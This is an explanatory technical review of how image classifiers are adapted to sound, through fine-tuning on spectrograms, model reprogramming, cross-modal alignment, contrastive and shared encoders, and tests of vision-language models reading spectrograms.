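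Palanisamy and colleagues attribute the gap to the small size of the collections. That fits ESC-50, which leaves only 32 training recordings for each sound. It fits GTZAN less well, because GTZAN has just 800 training clips, yet the gain was only three or four points. But those clips are six times as long as ESC-50's, and GTZAN's labels contain errors. The researchers cite an estimate that no model can exceed 94.5% accuracy on GTZAN, which leaves less room for improvement.

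### Which layers carry over

DenseNet has four blocks of layers, and further tests on ESC-50 showed which of them benefit from starting with weights learned on photographs. When the first three blocks started with photograph weights and the last one with random weights, accuracy was about 90%, as high as with photograph weights in all four. Freezing the first two blocks, so that only the rest could change during training, lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, while freezing the third lowered it by nearly 10.

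The researchers also removed blocks from the network. Accuracy stayed at about 90% without the fourth block and was still about 85% without the third and fourth. With only 18 of its 98 layers left, the network was more accurate than the complete network trained from random weights.

Palanisamy and colleagues explain these results by saying that image networks are excellent edge detectors. They used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each point of the input contributed to the output, and found that the important points followed the boundaries of high-energy regions. A vertical edge in a spectrogram marks the abrupt start or stop of a sound, and a horizontal edge marks the border of a steady tone. Both help to identify a sound, even though the filters learned to detect edges from photographs of animals and objects.

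The freezing tests support this view, since early layers are the ones that respond to edges. The integrated-gradients pictures are weaker evidence because there are only a handful of them. Weights learned from photographs might also help because they have sensible sizes, which makes the network easier to train. These experiments don't separate the two effects.

### Whether the advantage shrinks as audio data grows

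*AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) introduced the Audio Spectrogram Transformer and used far more sound to measure the benefit of training on photographs first. The network cuts a spectrogram into overlapping squares of 16 × 16 values and turns each square into a list of 768 numbers. Every layer can combine information from any two squares, so harmonics far apart in the spectrogram can interact in the first layer.

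The researchers had to adapt the starting weights, which came from a vision transformer. They averaged the weights for the three colour channels, because a spectrogram has only one channel, and replaced the final layer. They also adjusted the numbers that encode each square's position. The grid was 24 × 24 squares for photographs but is about 12 × 100 for a ten-second sound, so they cut its height and stretched its width. Randomising these position numbers instead lost about a fifth of the benefit of training on photographs. Some knowledge of how neighbouring squares relate evidently carries over, even though the vertical axis now represents pitch.

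The main test was AudioSet, a collection of about two million ten-second YouTube clips with 527 possible labels. A clip can have several labels, so the network scores each label separately. For each label, the test ranks all the clips by score. At each clip that has the label, it computes the share of clips up to that rank that have it, then averages these shares. If only two clips have the label and they rank first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. The mean of these averages over all labels is the mean average precision, or mAP.

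Training the network on photographs first raised its mean average precision on sound from 0.148 to 0.347 with 22,000 audio training clips, and from 0.366 to 0.459 with all two million. The gain fell by only about half when the amount of audio grew some ninetyfold.

Reusing image weights helps partly because the transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about pictures than a convolutional network and so needs more data. Pepino, Riera and Ferrer (2021), in *Study of positional encoding approaches for Audio Spectrogram Transformers*, note that the original design needed ImageNet to beat convolutional networks at all. They improved its results from random weights by changing how it represents position. Reusing image weights also restricts the design. Gong and colleagues found that tall, narrow strips in time order did slightly better than squares when training started from random weights (0.154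 against 0.143), but they kept the squares because no image network with such strips was available.

For a while, audio classifiers were routinely trained on photographs first. *CMKD* (2022) did this for every network it trained and called it a common technique. Newer systems instead learn first from AudioSet recordings without their labels, then from labelled ones. *Representation-Regularized Convolutional Audio Transformer for Audio Understanding* (2026) reports results for two of these systems, EAT and its own CAT. Those results appear below beside those of Gong and colleagues.

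| Model and first training data | AudioSet, about 20,000 labelled clips (mAP) | AudioSet, all labelled clips (mAP) | ESC-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST, none | 0.148 | 0.366 | not reported |
| AST, photographs | 0.347 | 0.459 | 88.7% |
| EAT, unlabelled audio | 0.402 | 0.486 | 95.9% |
| CAT, unlabelled audio | 0.478 | 0.502 | 98.6% |

The newer models differ from AST in design as well as in training data, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from training on audio first. A cleaner comparison is within AST itself, where adding AudioSet training between the photographs and ESC-50 raised accuracy on ESC-50 from 88.7% to 95.6%. Differences of a point or two between recent models may mean little. *BAT* (2026) lists a published score of 0.502 on the full AudioSet for a model called SSLAM, and 0.478 in what appears to be its own rerun.

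### Reprogramming a frozen network

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, whereas model reprogramming keeps them frozen and changes only the input and how the output is interpreted. *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022) traces the idea to a 2019 attack by Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, which made ImageNet classifiers classify handwritten digits and count squares with mediocre accuracy.

In the simplest version, the engineer places a small new input $x$ in the middle of a blank picture and learns a pattern $\delta$ for the border:

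$$\tilde{x} = \text{pad}(x) + M \odot \delta$$

The mask $M$ is 1 in the border and 0 where the input lies, and $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. Placing a 28 × 28 pixel image of a digit in the middle of ResNet-50's usual 224 × 224 input leaves 148,176 border values to learn across the three color channels. Training adjusts these values as it would adjust weights, and every input then gets the same border.

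The engineer also assigns a group of old labels $B_t$ to each new label $t$ and averages their probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{|B_t|} \sum_{s \in B_t} p_s$$

In Chen's example, the pictures are graphs of how activity in different brain regions correlates, and the labels tench, goldfish and hammerhead together stand for autism. If the classifier gives the three fish probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score for autism is their average, 0.2. The method needs at least as many old labels as new ones, and the new input can be no larger than the classifier's original input. A task with 50 possible sounds and five-second mel spectrograms of 64,000 values each would meet both limits for ResNet-50.

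Engineers can choose the groups by running the new data through the unmodified network and noting which old labels it gives each new class. Chen reports that this gives better results than assigning labels at random. The network's wrong answers must therefore carry some information about the new classes before any training on them.

Suppose a photo classifier receives 100 recordings of thunder and 100 of doorbells. It labels 80 of the thunder recordings "goldfish" and 20 "baseball player", and it labels 80 of the doorbell recordings "baseball player" and 20 "goldfish". Every label is wrong, but someone who reads "goldfish" as thunder and "baseball player" as a doorbell will be right 80% of the time.

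In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) did something similar with DNA. Their program learned a coloured patch for each of the four DNA letters and laid out a 60-letter sequence as a mosaic. The task was to identify which of two kinds of gene boundary, if either, the sequence contained. Ten ImageNet labels stood for each of the three possible answers, so the top label gave the result.

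A frozen ResNet-50 trained on photographs reached 94.48% in this way, slightly better than a network built for sequences and trained from scratch (93.26%). A frozen ResNet-50 with random weights reached only 48.57%, so training on photographs had given the first network something useful for the task. The difference was much smaller for Inception (95.10% with trained weights and 91.22% with random ones), where the learned patches may explain much of the result. Neekhara and colleagues also hid the mosaic as faint changes to an ordinary photograph, and ResNet-50 still reached 94.27%.

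In *Low-Resource Music Genre Classification with Cross-Modal Neural Model Reprogramming*, Hung, Yang and colleagues (2022) reprogrammed an AST that had already been trained on both photographs and AudioSet. They used a partly corrected version of GTZAN, so their scores aren't comparable with those from 2020. Accuracy was only 0.503 when they added the same learned noise pattern to every recording. It reached 0.828 when they used a small network to alter each spectrogram individually and pass information from AST's middle layers to its classifier.

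That method trained about 236,000 numbers, whereas fine-tuning all 88 million scored only 0.772, probably because there were just 443 training clips. A small new classifier on top of AST's frozen features scored 0.831, effectively the same as reprogramming's 0.828, since the difference is less than one of the 290 test clips. Hung and colleagues also report that an AST trained on photographs and AudioSet did 2.8% better than one trained on AudioSet alone, which suggests that photographs can still help a network trained on plenty of sound.

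### Aligning new data with old features

Cross-modal fine-tuning extends retraining to data that may look nothing like a picture. The engineer adds a new input layer, called an embedder, that converts the data into the format the old network accepts. The embedder usually starts with random weights, so its early output is unlike anything the network learned from. If all the layers train together, the old ones adjust to this output and lose some of what they had learned. Training the embedder first makes its output more like the data the old layers were trained on.

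Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer*. They fine-tuned copies of an image network on four kinds of data, then checked how well each copy's features still separated photographs of animals and vehicles. Fine-tuning on other photographs, or on pictures projected onto a sphere, preserved or improved the features. Fine-tuning on muscle signals or on FSD50K, a collection of sound events, damaged them, and the damage from sound was large. Sound was also the furthest of the four from images by the paper's own measure of distance.

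The researchers compared several ways of preparing the embedder. An earlier method, ORCA, trains it until the overall distribution of embedded sounds is similar to that of embedded images. Their own method, MoNA, simulates a step of fine-tuning, checks how well the network can still tell images apart, and adjusts the embedder to limit the loss of that ability. The table gives the results for FSD50K, converted to mAP.

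| Method | mAP on FSD50K |
|---|---|
| Train from random weights | 0.25 |
| Keep the image network frozen, train the new input and output layers | 0.28 |
| Fine-tune everything at once | 0.37 |
| ORCA, then fine-tune | 0.44 |
| MoNA, then fine-tune | 0.45 |

On ESC-50, the error was 30.00% from random weights, 27.50% with plain fine-tuning, 12.75% with ORCA and 9.64% with MoNA. Plain fine-tuning did unusually badly here, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of alignment. In 2020, plain fine-tuning gave DenseNet an error of 8.84% on the same dataset, lower than MoNA's. DenseNet kept its original first layer and took the spectrogram as an image, while the plain version in this comparison began with a new embedder. That may explain some of the gap, although starting the embedder from the image network's own weights made no difference to plain fine-tuning on FSD50K.

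The study's AudioSet results are hard to interpret. The study labels them as coming from the 20,000-clip set, but the scores for random weights and plain fine-tuning match, to three decimal places, those that Gong and colleagues reported for all two million clips.

Plain fine-tuning sometimes did worse than starting from random weights. This happened with heart recordings, series of satellite readings and DNA, all sequences for which Ma and colleagues started from a language model instead of an image network. On the satellite data, the error was 12.38% when starting from random weights and 13.86% with plain fine-tuning. MoNA reduced it to 11.13%, so the pretrained weights were useful once the embedder had prepared the data.

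Matching the overall distributions isn't always enough. Tran, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Modal Fine-Tuning*, proved a bound on the new task's error that separates the possible causes:

$$\text{err}_{\text{new}} \le \text{err}_{\text{old}} + \text{alignment} + \text{distortion} + \text{fitting}$$

The alignment term is the distance between the features of the old and new data. Distortion measures how uncertain the new label remains when the old network's label is known, and fitting measures how far the final predictor is from the best one for those features. Unlike the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, this bound allows the two tasks to have different labels.

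Tran and colleagues estimate distortion by counting how often each old label occurs with each new one. In the invented case of thunder and doorbells, the remaining uncertainty is

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$$

Distortion would be 0 if the sound could always be identified from the old label, and 0.69 if the label gave no information about the sound. If an embedder made half the thunder recordings look like goldfish and half like baseball players, and did the same with the doorbells, the sounds as a group could match the photographs perfectly, but distortion would be at its maximum of 0.69. The final stage of training would then have to separate thunder from doorbells, perhaps by memorising a small set of recordings.

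A method that reduces alignment distance and distortion together was best or joint best on eight of ten tasks. On FSD50K, it tied with MoNA and another earlier method at 0.45. Tran and colleagues also found correlations of at least 0.965 between the sum of the two terms and the error on three tasks. They calculated these correlations across successive stages of training on each task. Two quantities that both fall during training will usually correlate, so the results don't show that the sum can predict which new tasks will benefit.

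### Do different modalities lead to the same features?

A more ambitious explanation for successful transfer is that images and sounds are different records of the same world. A thunderstorm can appear in a photograph, a sound recording or a written weather report, and a network that handles any of these well may need to represent the storm. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks grow, their representations of different modalities converge on a shared one, according to *Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025).

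Gupta and colleagues worked out how this could help even when no recording comes with a matching picture. In their simplified model, an image $X$ and a sound $Y$ depend on shared quantities $\theta_c$ and on others that affect only one modality:

$$X = A_c\theta_c + A_x\theta_x + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = B_c\theta_c + B_y\theta_y + \text{noise}$$

Each independent observation adds information about $\theta_c$. If an image measures a shared quantity with a variance of 1, then 100 images reduce the variance of the estimate to 0.01. Adding 100 sounds that each measure it with a variance of 4 provides as much information as 25 more images and reduces the variance to 0.008. If images don't measure some shared quantity at all, a single sound can add more information about it than any number of extra images. Gupta and colleagues report that training one shared network on unmatched data from several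 modalities improved its results on images and on sound.

The proof assumes that the shared quantities exist and that the researcher knows how each observation depends on them, so it isn't evidence that real networks converge. The damage Ma and colleagues saw is weak evidence against strong convergence, because a network whose image features already suited sound shouldn't need to lose them. But they tested a network of modest size, and the proposal is about what happens as networks grow.

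Even if image and sound networks converge on similar representations, an unmodified image classifier would still produce meaningless output from audio. Two networks can both place thunder close to lightning and far from doorbells while using completely different numbers. The proposal also compares an image network's response to pictures with a sound network's response to sounds, and an image classifier given a spectrogram has no sound network to process it.

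### Separating the labels, the features and the training goal

The label set is the easiest of an image classifier's task-specific limits to change. A new final layer contains less than half a percent of the retrained ResNet-50's parameters, and reprogramming can work without one.

Some of the features are more specific to images than others. DenseNet's first two blocks performed almost as well on sound when their weights were left as they were after training on photographs, but its third block had to be retrained. Ma and colleagues' frozen image network, even with new input and output layers, was barely better at recognising sound events than a network trained from scratch. An engineer who changed only the labels would therefore get a working sound classifier, but often a poor one.

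Retraining leaves the third cause of narrowness, the training goal, in place. Training on ESC-50 rewards only choosing correctly among 50 sounds and does nothing to preserve the network's ability to recognize a goldfish. The retrained DenseNet would return the name of a sound if given a photograph of one.

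## Building one model for images, sound and text

Identifying both objects in images and sounds in recordings requires either two networks or one system that handles both. Designs for such a system range from choosing a separate network for each type of input to processing images, sound and text with the same weights.

### Sending each input to its own model

A router takes any input, identifies what kind it is, passes it to the task-specific model for that kind and returns that model's answer unchanged. A photograph of a goldfish goes to the photo classifier, which returns "goldfish", and a recording of thunder goes to the sound classifier, which returns "thunder". The simplest router reads the file type. A learned router is itself a small classifier whose labels are the available models.

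Using a router to send each input to a specialized model is often good enough. If the router picks the right model 99% of the time, and each model is right on about 90% of the inputs it was built for, then about 0.99 × 0.90 = 89% of the answers are correct. An engineer can also replace one model without retraining the others.

A router has the same weakness as the classifiers behind it, because its list of destinations is fixed. If it checks only the file type, it sends a spectrogram saved as a PNG to the photo classifier. A router also can't combine two models' outputs. If a video shows an empty room while a dog barks outside, the photo classifier may return "sofa" and the sound classifier "bark", but neither can detect that the dog is out of sight.

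Some large networks use a mixture of experts, in which an internal router chooses which groups of weights process each piece of input. Lau, Rehman and colleagues (2026) object in *Omni-C* that this design adds parameters and computation for the routing.

### Training matching inputs to have similar features

Contrastive training uses matching pairs, such as a photograph and its caption, or a video and its soundtrack. One encoder turns the first item in each pair into a list of numbers, and another turns the second item into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that the lists from a matching pair point in similar directions and those from mismatched pairs don't. A program can then score how similar any two inputs are and use those scores to find the recording that best fits a picture.

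Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Vinci*, use a loss of this kind for videos and their soundtracks. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and sound $j$, softmax with CLIP's scale $\tau$ turns each picture's similarities into probabilities:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{i1}/\tau} + e^{s_{i2}/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_{iN}/\tau}}$$

Picture $i$ belongs with sound $i$, so the loss for $N$ pairs depends on the probabilities of the correct matches:

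$$L = -\frac{\ln q_{11} + \ln q_{22} + \dots + \ln q_{NN}}{N}$$

A second loss swaps the roles of pictures and sounds, and training lowers the average of the two.

Suppose three pairs have these similarities partway through training:

| Picture | Bark | Thunder | Doorbell ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Storm | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Doorbell | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With $\tau = 0.1$, the dog picture gives its own sound a probability of $e^6/(e^6+e^2+e^4) = 0.87$, which adds $-\ln 0.87 = 0.14$ to the sum. The storm picture gives thunder 0.94 and adds 0.07. The doorbell picture gives its own ring only 0.27, because the picture is more similar to the bark, and adds 1.33. The average is 0.51. The average from each sound to the three pictures is 0.38, so the total loss, which is the mean of the two averages, is 0.45. Encoders that made all the similarities equal would have a loss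 of $\ln 3$, or 1.10.

Most of the loss comes from the doorbell, so it has the largest effect on how training changes the encoders. If training raised the doorbell picture's similarity to the ring to 0.7 and lowered its similarity to the bark to 0.2, the ring's probability given that picture would be 0.99. Real batches contain hundreds or thousands of pairs, so the right match is harder to pick out and the encoders must learn finer distinctions.

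CLIP learned to match images with text from 400 million pairs. AudioCLIP, from 2022, added a third encoder, for sound, and trained on matching sets of sound, images and text. ImageBind, from 2023, covered six modalities: images, text, sound, depth, heat and movement. It trained on images paired with each of the other modalities, so the representations of a recording of thunder and the word "thunder" could end up close together because both were close to those of storm pictures.

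This indirect link seems weaker than a direct one. *When Does Sharing Work?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for matching recordings with captions from the AudioCaps collection. ImageBind ranked the correct match first 9.3% of the time, compared with 35.4% for CLAP-Fusion, which trained directly on recordings with captions. The two models also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

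A contrastive model on its own doesn't write answers. Like CLIP, it only ranks the candidates that the user supplies.

### Connecting encoders to a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Engineers can add pictures and sounds to this sequence. An image encoder and an audio encoder compute features from them, and small networks called projectors convert those features into lists of the length the language model uses. The language model then processes the picture tokens, the sound tokens and the user's question together and generates an answer in its own words, so it isn't restricted to a fixed set of labels.

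OmniVinci is a model with nine billion parameters from the chip company NVIDIA. To build it, Ye and colleagues started with an existing language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on vision and on audio separately, then on both together, using 24 million example conversations in all.

The language model needs to know which sounds go with which pictures. OmniVinci first puts the tokens in order of time, so that the frames from the first few seconds come just before the sound from those seconds. It also marks the time of each token by rotating pairs of its numbers. For a token at time $t$, the angle of rotation is $\omega_i t$, where

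$$\omega_i = \frac{2\pi}{T_{\max}\,\theta^{i/C}}$$

Here $i$ is the position in a list of $C$ numbers, $T_{\max}$ is a chosen length of time, and $\theta$ sets how quickly the rotation slows down along the list. If $T_{\max}$ is 60 seconds, the fastest pair completes a full circle in a minute, so in the tokens for a bark at 15 seconds, that pair has turned a quarter circle. The slower pairs help distinguish times that are far apart. The contrastive loss above trains the projectors to give matching pictures and sounds similar features.

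The researchers tested each addition in a smaller training run. On Daily-Omni, a set of questions about videos with sound, a model that only joined the tokens scored 54.6%. Ordering the tokens by time raised the score to 61.0%, and adding the rotations raised it to 65.7%. The contrastive loss added only 0.2 points there, but 6.1 on OmniBench, whose questions are about still images and sound.

Training data that combined images and sound was harder to find. Ye and colleagues used separate models to caption the pictures and the sound of a deep-sea exploration video. The model given the pictures described the video as being about human technology, while the model given the sound described it as being about the Earth's interior. They had a language model merge and correct such captions, then generated training questions from the results.

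On Video-MME, a general test of video understanding, a version of OmniVinci that used only pictures scored 61.7% without subtitles. Training with the soundtrack raised the score to 63.8%, and adding questions generated from merged captions raised it to 67.4%. On short videos, the score fell from 74.2% to 71.3% with the soundtrack alone, then rose to 76.8% with the generated questions. The versions differ in how much training they had, so sound may not account for the whole gain.

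OmniVinci lost little of its ability with still images by learning to use sound. NVILA, a model of similar size for images and video, scored higher on eight of 12 image tests, OmniVinci scored higher on three, and they tied on one. NVILA never led by more than 2.2 points.

### Following a ten-second clip through a shared encoder

In a design like OmniVinci's, separate encoders process the picture and the sound before the language model combines them. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Tencent that uses one encoder for both. The system has five billion parameters, counting those in its language model, and it turns documents, pictures, recordings and videos into a written record of what they contain and where or when each thing occurs.

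A ten-second video might show a dog barking in the fourth second and a man saying "be quiet" in the seventh. At a common rate of 16,000 samples per second, its soundtrack is a row of 160,000 numbers. The system turns these into a mel spectrogram, which has about 1,000 columns if they are spaced 10 milliseconds apart. Filters then shorten the time axis by sliding along it several columns at a time, and the system converts each remaining position into a token. The paper calls the fixed number of tokens per second $r_a$. If $r_a$ were 25, the soundtrack would become 250 tokens.

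The system also takes frames from the video, for example two per second, and cuts each one into small patches. It multiplies the pixel values in each patch by a table of weights to make a token. Only the input stages and two small output stages differ between pictures and sound. The stages in between use the same weights for both. Shen and colleagues copied these weights from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small language model trained on text, and then trained them further.

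Each picture token has three position numbers, for time, height and width, while a sound token effectively uses only time. The encoder has to put frames and sounds on a common clock. It moves the clock forward by 1 for each sound token and, for each frame, by

$$\Delta t = \frac{r_a}{\text{frames per second}} = \frac{25}{2} = 12.5$$

Half a second of sound is also 12.5 tokens, so the two stay in step.

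In most of the encoder's layers, tokens combine only with others from the same frame or the same chunk of sound. Four layers also let frames combine with the sound that accompanies them, so the encoder can connect the bark with the dog's open mouth before the language model receives either. The encoder then merges neighbouring tokens to shorten the sequence and converts them to the form the language model takes as input.

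The language model writes a record divided into timed segments. For this clip, one segment might label the sound from 00:00:03 to 00:00:04 as "dog barking", and another might list a speaker and the words "be quiet" from 00:00:06 to 00:00:07. Any other language model, even one that accepts only text, could use this record to determine whether the man spoke before or after the dog barked.

The record may contain mistakes. On 938 test recordings, Youtu-Parsing-Omni scored 78.1 out of 100, slightly above an earlier Google model, Gemini-3-Pro, at 76.7. It had the best timing score of the four systems compared, but that score was only 53.9. It was the worst at transcribing speech, scoring 77.9 while the others scored between 83.6 and 84.6. Shen and colleagues scored all four with their own software because the test's creators hadn't released a complete version.

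### Does sharing an encoder cost accuracy?

A shared encoder has to fit everything it learns about images, sound and text into one set of weights, so it might well lose some accuracy. It could also gain accuracy if learning what dogs look like helped it recognise barking. All the evidence here comes from the developers of shared encoders, who have an interest in the outcome.

Lau and colleagues trained one 12-layer network, Omni-C, on photographs, sound and text, and compared it with three networks of the same design, each trained on only one of these modalities. Each modality had about 1.28 million examples, from ImageNet, AudioSet and Wikipedia. The examples weren't matched across modalities. The researchers made two altered versions of each example, for instance by cropping a photograph or masking part of a spectrogram, and used a contrastive loss to give the two versions similar features.

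They tested the networks on nine image tasks, four sound tasks and four text tasks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Further training on each task | Network | Images | Sound | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Separate | 36.4% | 13.0% | 42.7% |
| None | Shared | 35.7% | 9.9% | 34.7% |
| New final layer only | Separate | 64.7% | 33.1% | 60.9% |
| New final layer only | Shared | 63.6% | 34.9% | 61.3% |
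| Fine-tuning about 12% of the weights | Separate | 84.1% | 61.1% | 84.3% |
| Fine-tuning about 12% of the weights | Shared | 82.1% | 58.1% | 81.7% |

Without further training, the shared network scored eight points lower on text and three points lower on sound than the separate networks. A new final layer removed those gaps, so the shared features must still have contained most of the useful information. Every network did best after fine-tuning, but the shared network was then two to three points behind on images, sound and text.

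Omni-C was only partly shared across modalities. Each modality had its own input stage and, during training, its own small network after the shared layers. When Lau and colleagues replaced those small networks with a single one, image accuracy, measured with a new final layer, fell from 63.6% to 58.7%.

The main benefit is a smaller model. For tasks that link images with text, Omni-C needs 111.9 million parameters, while two separate networks need 196.4 million. Lau and colleagues report that Omni-C also matched separate networks at linking sound to text labels, with an accuracy of 4.5% against 4.4%. That result means little, because choosing labels at random on the same four tasks would be right about 3.6% of the time.

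Shen and colleagues tested sharing at a larger scale, in an experiment separate from their final system. They compared a shared encoder with two existing encoders, SigLIP-2 for pictures and SenseVoice-small for speech, which together had about 50% more parameters. When the shared encoder started from random weights, it averaged 1.3 points lower on six picture tests, but its speech transcripts had a lower error rate, 2.14% compared with 2.43%.

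Starting the shared encoder from a text model's weights reduced the gap on the six tests to 0.4 points. On a test of reading text in pictures, its score rose from 636 to 767 out of 1,000, above the separate encoders' 690. But it scored lower than the randomly started version on a test of spatial perception (43.4% against 52.9%). So the weights an encoder starts from can matter more than whether it is shared.

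Sun and colleagues, from the Chinese company Alibaba, make the strongest claim for sharing. They began with a SigLIP 2 image encoder and trained it further on 170 million images, 42 million videos, 42 million audio recordings and 30 million videos with sound, all with captions. One modality can dominate training if its examples change the weights more than the others' do. To prevent this, they made each update by adding up the changes computed from a fixed mix of all four kinds of data.

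Omni-C shrinks a ten-second spectrogram to 256 × 128 values and cuts it into 32 squares, each covering 1.25 seconds and a quarter of the frequency bands. Sun and colleagues' encoder instead uses filters that slide only along the time axis and cover all 128 bands at once, so they process a note's harmonics together. This encoder turns a spectrogram with 1,000 columns into about 500 tokens.

The training loss also differs from CLIP's. It treats every combination of input and caption as a separate yes-or-no question:

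$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(y_{ij}(s\, z_i \cdot u_j + b)\big)$$

Here $z_i$ and $u_j$ are the features of the input and the caption, $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets the scale $s$ and the constant $b$. Using the similarities from the doorbell example with $s = 10$ and $b = -5$, the doorbell picture has a probability of 0.27 of matching its ring, 0.50 of matching the bark and 0.02 of matching thunder. These probabilities don't have to add up to one, so an unfamiliar input could get a low probability for everything. However, the SigLIP2 results of Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that low probabilities are not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

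The table compares the shared encoder with the image encoder it started from and with the best specialist model that Sun and colleagues list for each video or sound test. The caption tests measure how often the correct match ranks first.

| Test | Shared encoder | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.1% | 84.1% (starting encoder) |
| ImageNet-A, difficult photographs | 84.1% | 79.3% (starting encoder) |
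| ImageNet-Sketch | 72.0% | 75.5% (starting encoder) |
| Finding captions for photographs (COCO) | 74.3% | 71.7% (starting encoder) |
| Matching videos and captions (MSR-VTT) | 54.2% | 51.4% (VideoPrism-B) |
| Matching sounds and captions (AudioCaps) | 42.2% | 41.7% (GLAP) |
| Matching sounds and captions (Clotho) | 19.4% | 19.4% (GLAP) |

The table doesn't establish Sun and colleagues' claim that joint training improves each modality over its separately trained counterpart. To test it, they would need to train the same network on one modality alone, such as the 42 million recordings, and they report no such result. GLAP differed in design and training data, and the shared encoder saw many more images than the encoder it started from. The researchers also adjusted the similarity scores for the sound tests only. As they describe it, the adjustment shouldn't change which match ranks first,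 but it makes the half-point lead on AudioCaps harder to interpret.

They acknowledge that specialist models trained on more relevant data still do better at understanding long speech and detecting fine-grained sound events, but they expect more audio data to narrow the gap. Their results show that one encoder can be competitive in several modalities at once, which ImageBind, for example, was not.

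### Adding a modality that was missing from training

None of these designs prepares a model for a kind of signal it wasn't trained on. To handle radar, which measures the distance and speed of objects from reflected radio waves, a router needs a radar model to send the readings to. Contrastive training needs a radar encoder and many readings matched with pictures or captions. A language model needs a radar encoder, a projector and examples that connect radar readings with words.

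A shared encoder reduces this work but doesn't remove it. Shen and colleagues note that a new modality would need its own input stage and projector, and that the shared weights would still need training on the new input.

If someone skips that training and draws the radar readings as a picture, the original problem returns. The image encoder computes features as it would for any other picture, and the language model writes something about them. The language model may recognise a radar plot if its training included captioned examples. Otherwise, its description is no more reliably connected to the objects in front of the radar than the label "goldfish" is to thunder. The model can at least write that it doesn't recognise the input, but its design doesn't ensure that it will.

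Engineers can reduce the extra training by reusing what a model has already learned about images. Lau and colleagues describe a robot-control system called OmniVLA that adds infrared, millimetre-wave radar and sound. It overlays each sensor's readings on an ordinary colour image at the matching positions, so a reflection from a box appears on top of the box. The engineers fine-tune a model already trained on colour images, with a small projector for each sensor. This takes less data than starting from scratch, but they still have to collect examples from each sensor and work out where its readings belong in the image.

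## How well general-purpose models interpret sound

A general-purpose model can receive a sound as audio or as a picture of its spectrogram, and many current models accept only the picture. In *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) searched companies' documentation for models they could test on recordings. Google's Gemini models accept audio. Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5, Meta's Muse Spark and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 don't, although OpenAI and Moonshot have separate audio models. When the researchers uploaded a recording to Meta's assistant anyway, it rejected the file and prompted them for an image.

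### Naming everyday sounds from spectrograms

*Vision Language Models Are Few-Shot Audio Spectrogram Classifiers* (Dixit, Heller and Donahue, 2024) tested six vision-language models on spectrograms of recordings from ESC-10, which covers ten of the 50 sounds in ESC-50, including rain, helicopters and dogs. The prompt explained what a spectrogram is, listed the ten sounds and asked for the most likely one, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

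OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, naming 27.5% of the first 80 recordings correctly. Drawing the frequency axis with even spacing raised this to 35%. With one labelled spectrogram of each sound in the prompt, the score rose to 70%, and choosing more typical examples raised it to 73.75%. Three audio researchers who saw the same examples scored 57.5%, 67.5% and 71.25%. Pooling their answers gave 72.5%, one recording fewer than GPT-4o's best result. The people and the model made similar mistakes, such as confusing dogs with sneezes.

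That near-tie overstates GPT-4o's performance, because Dixit and colleagues had used the same 80 recordings to choose the drawing settings and to compare ways of picking examples. GPT-4o scored 59% on all 400 recordings, which was still better than the 49.62% that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of the time, scored when given the audio itself.

Given spectrograms, 50 sounds to choose from and one example of each, GPT-4o correctly identified 14% of a sample of 100 recordings. Guessing would give 2%, so it got some information from the spectrograms. But an image network retrained on spectrograms reaches about 91% on the full ESC-50.

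### Reading words from spectrograms

Loakman, James and Lin (2025), in *Seeing isn't Hearing*, tested whether vision-language models could identify a spoken word from its spectrogram. They recorded 4,068 English words with synthetic voices and drew a spectrogram of each. Every question offered the right word and three others: one similar in sound, one very different and one in between. Six open models, with 7 to 38 billion parameters, scored around 25%, the same as guessing.

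One of the researchers, a trained phonetician, got 75 out of 100 right, so the pictures held enough information. A speech recogniser given the audio transcribed 87.56% of the test words exactly.

The researchers then fine-tuned the three smaller models on similar questions. Scores rose, but the models did no better with the picture than without it, so they had probably learned patterns in the answer options. One such pattern was obvious in an early version of the test, where the right word and the closest wrong one often differed by a single sound, like "sheer" and "cheer". Models learned to reach 50% on that version without any picture.

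GPT-4o may have done so much better on everyday sounds because the task was easier. A ticking clock makes a row of thin vertical lines, while rain fills the whole picture. Words differ in finer details, such as the height of the energy bands that distinguish one vowel from another. The models also differed, since Loakman and colleagues tested no leading commercial ones. Including examples in the prompt doubled GPT-4o's score, but a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on more than 3,000 words didn't teach the smaller models to use the picture.

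With far more training, a language model can learn to transcribe speech from spectrograms. In *LLM can Read Spectrogram*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Microsoft language model on about 64,000 hours of transcribed speech. Their system passes the spectrogram through a few small filters and a projector, with no separate speech encoder. Its word error rate averaged 7.12% across eight collections of recordings, or about one word in 14, compared with 5.61% for a version that kept the trained encoder. In a separate comparison on Microsoft's own recordings, leaving out the encoder raised the error rate by 11.3%. With ten times as much training data, the increase was only 3.8%.

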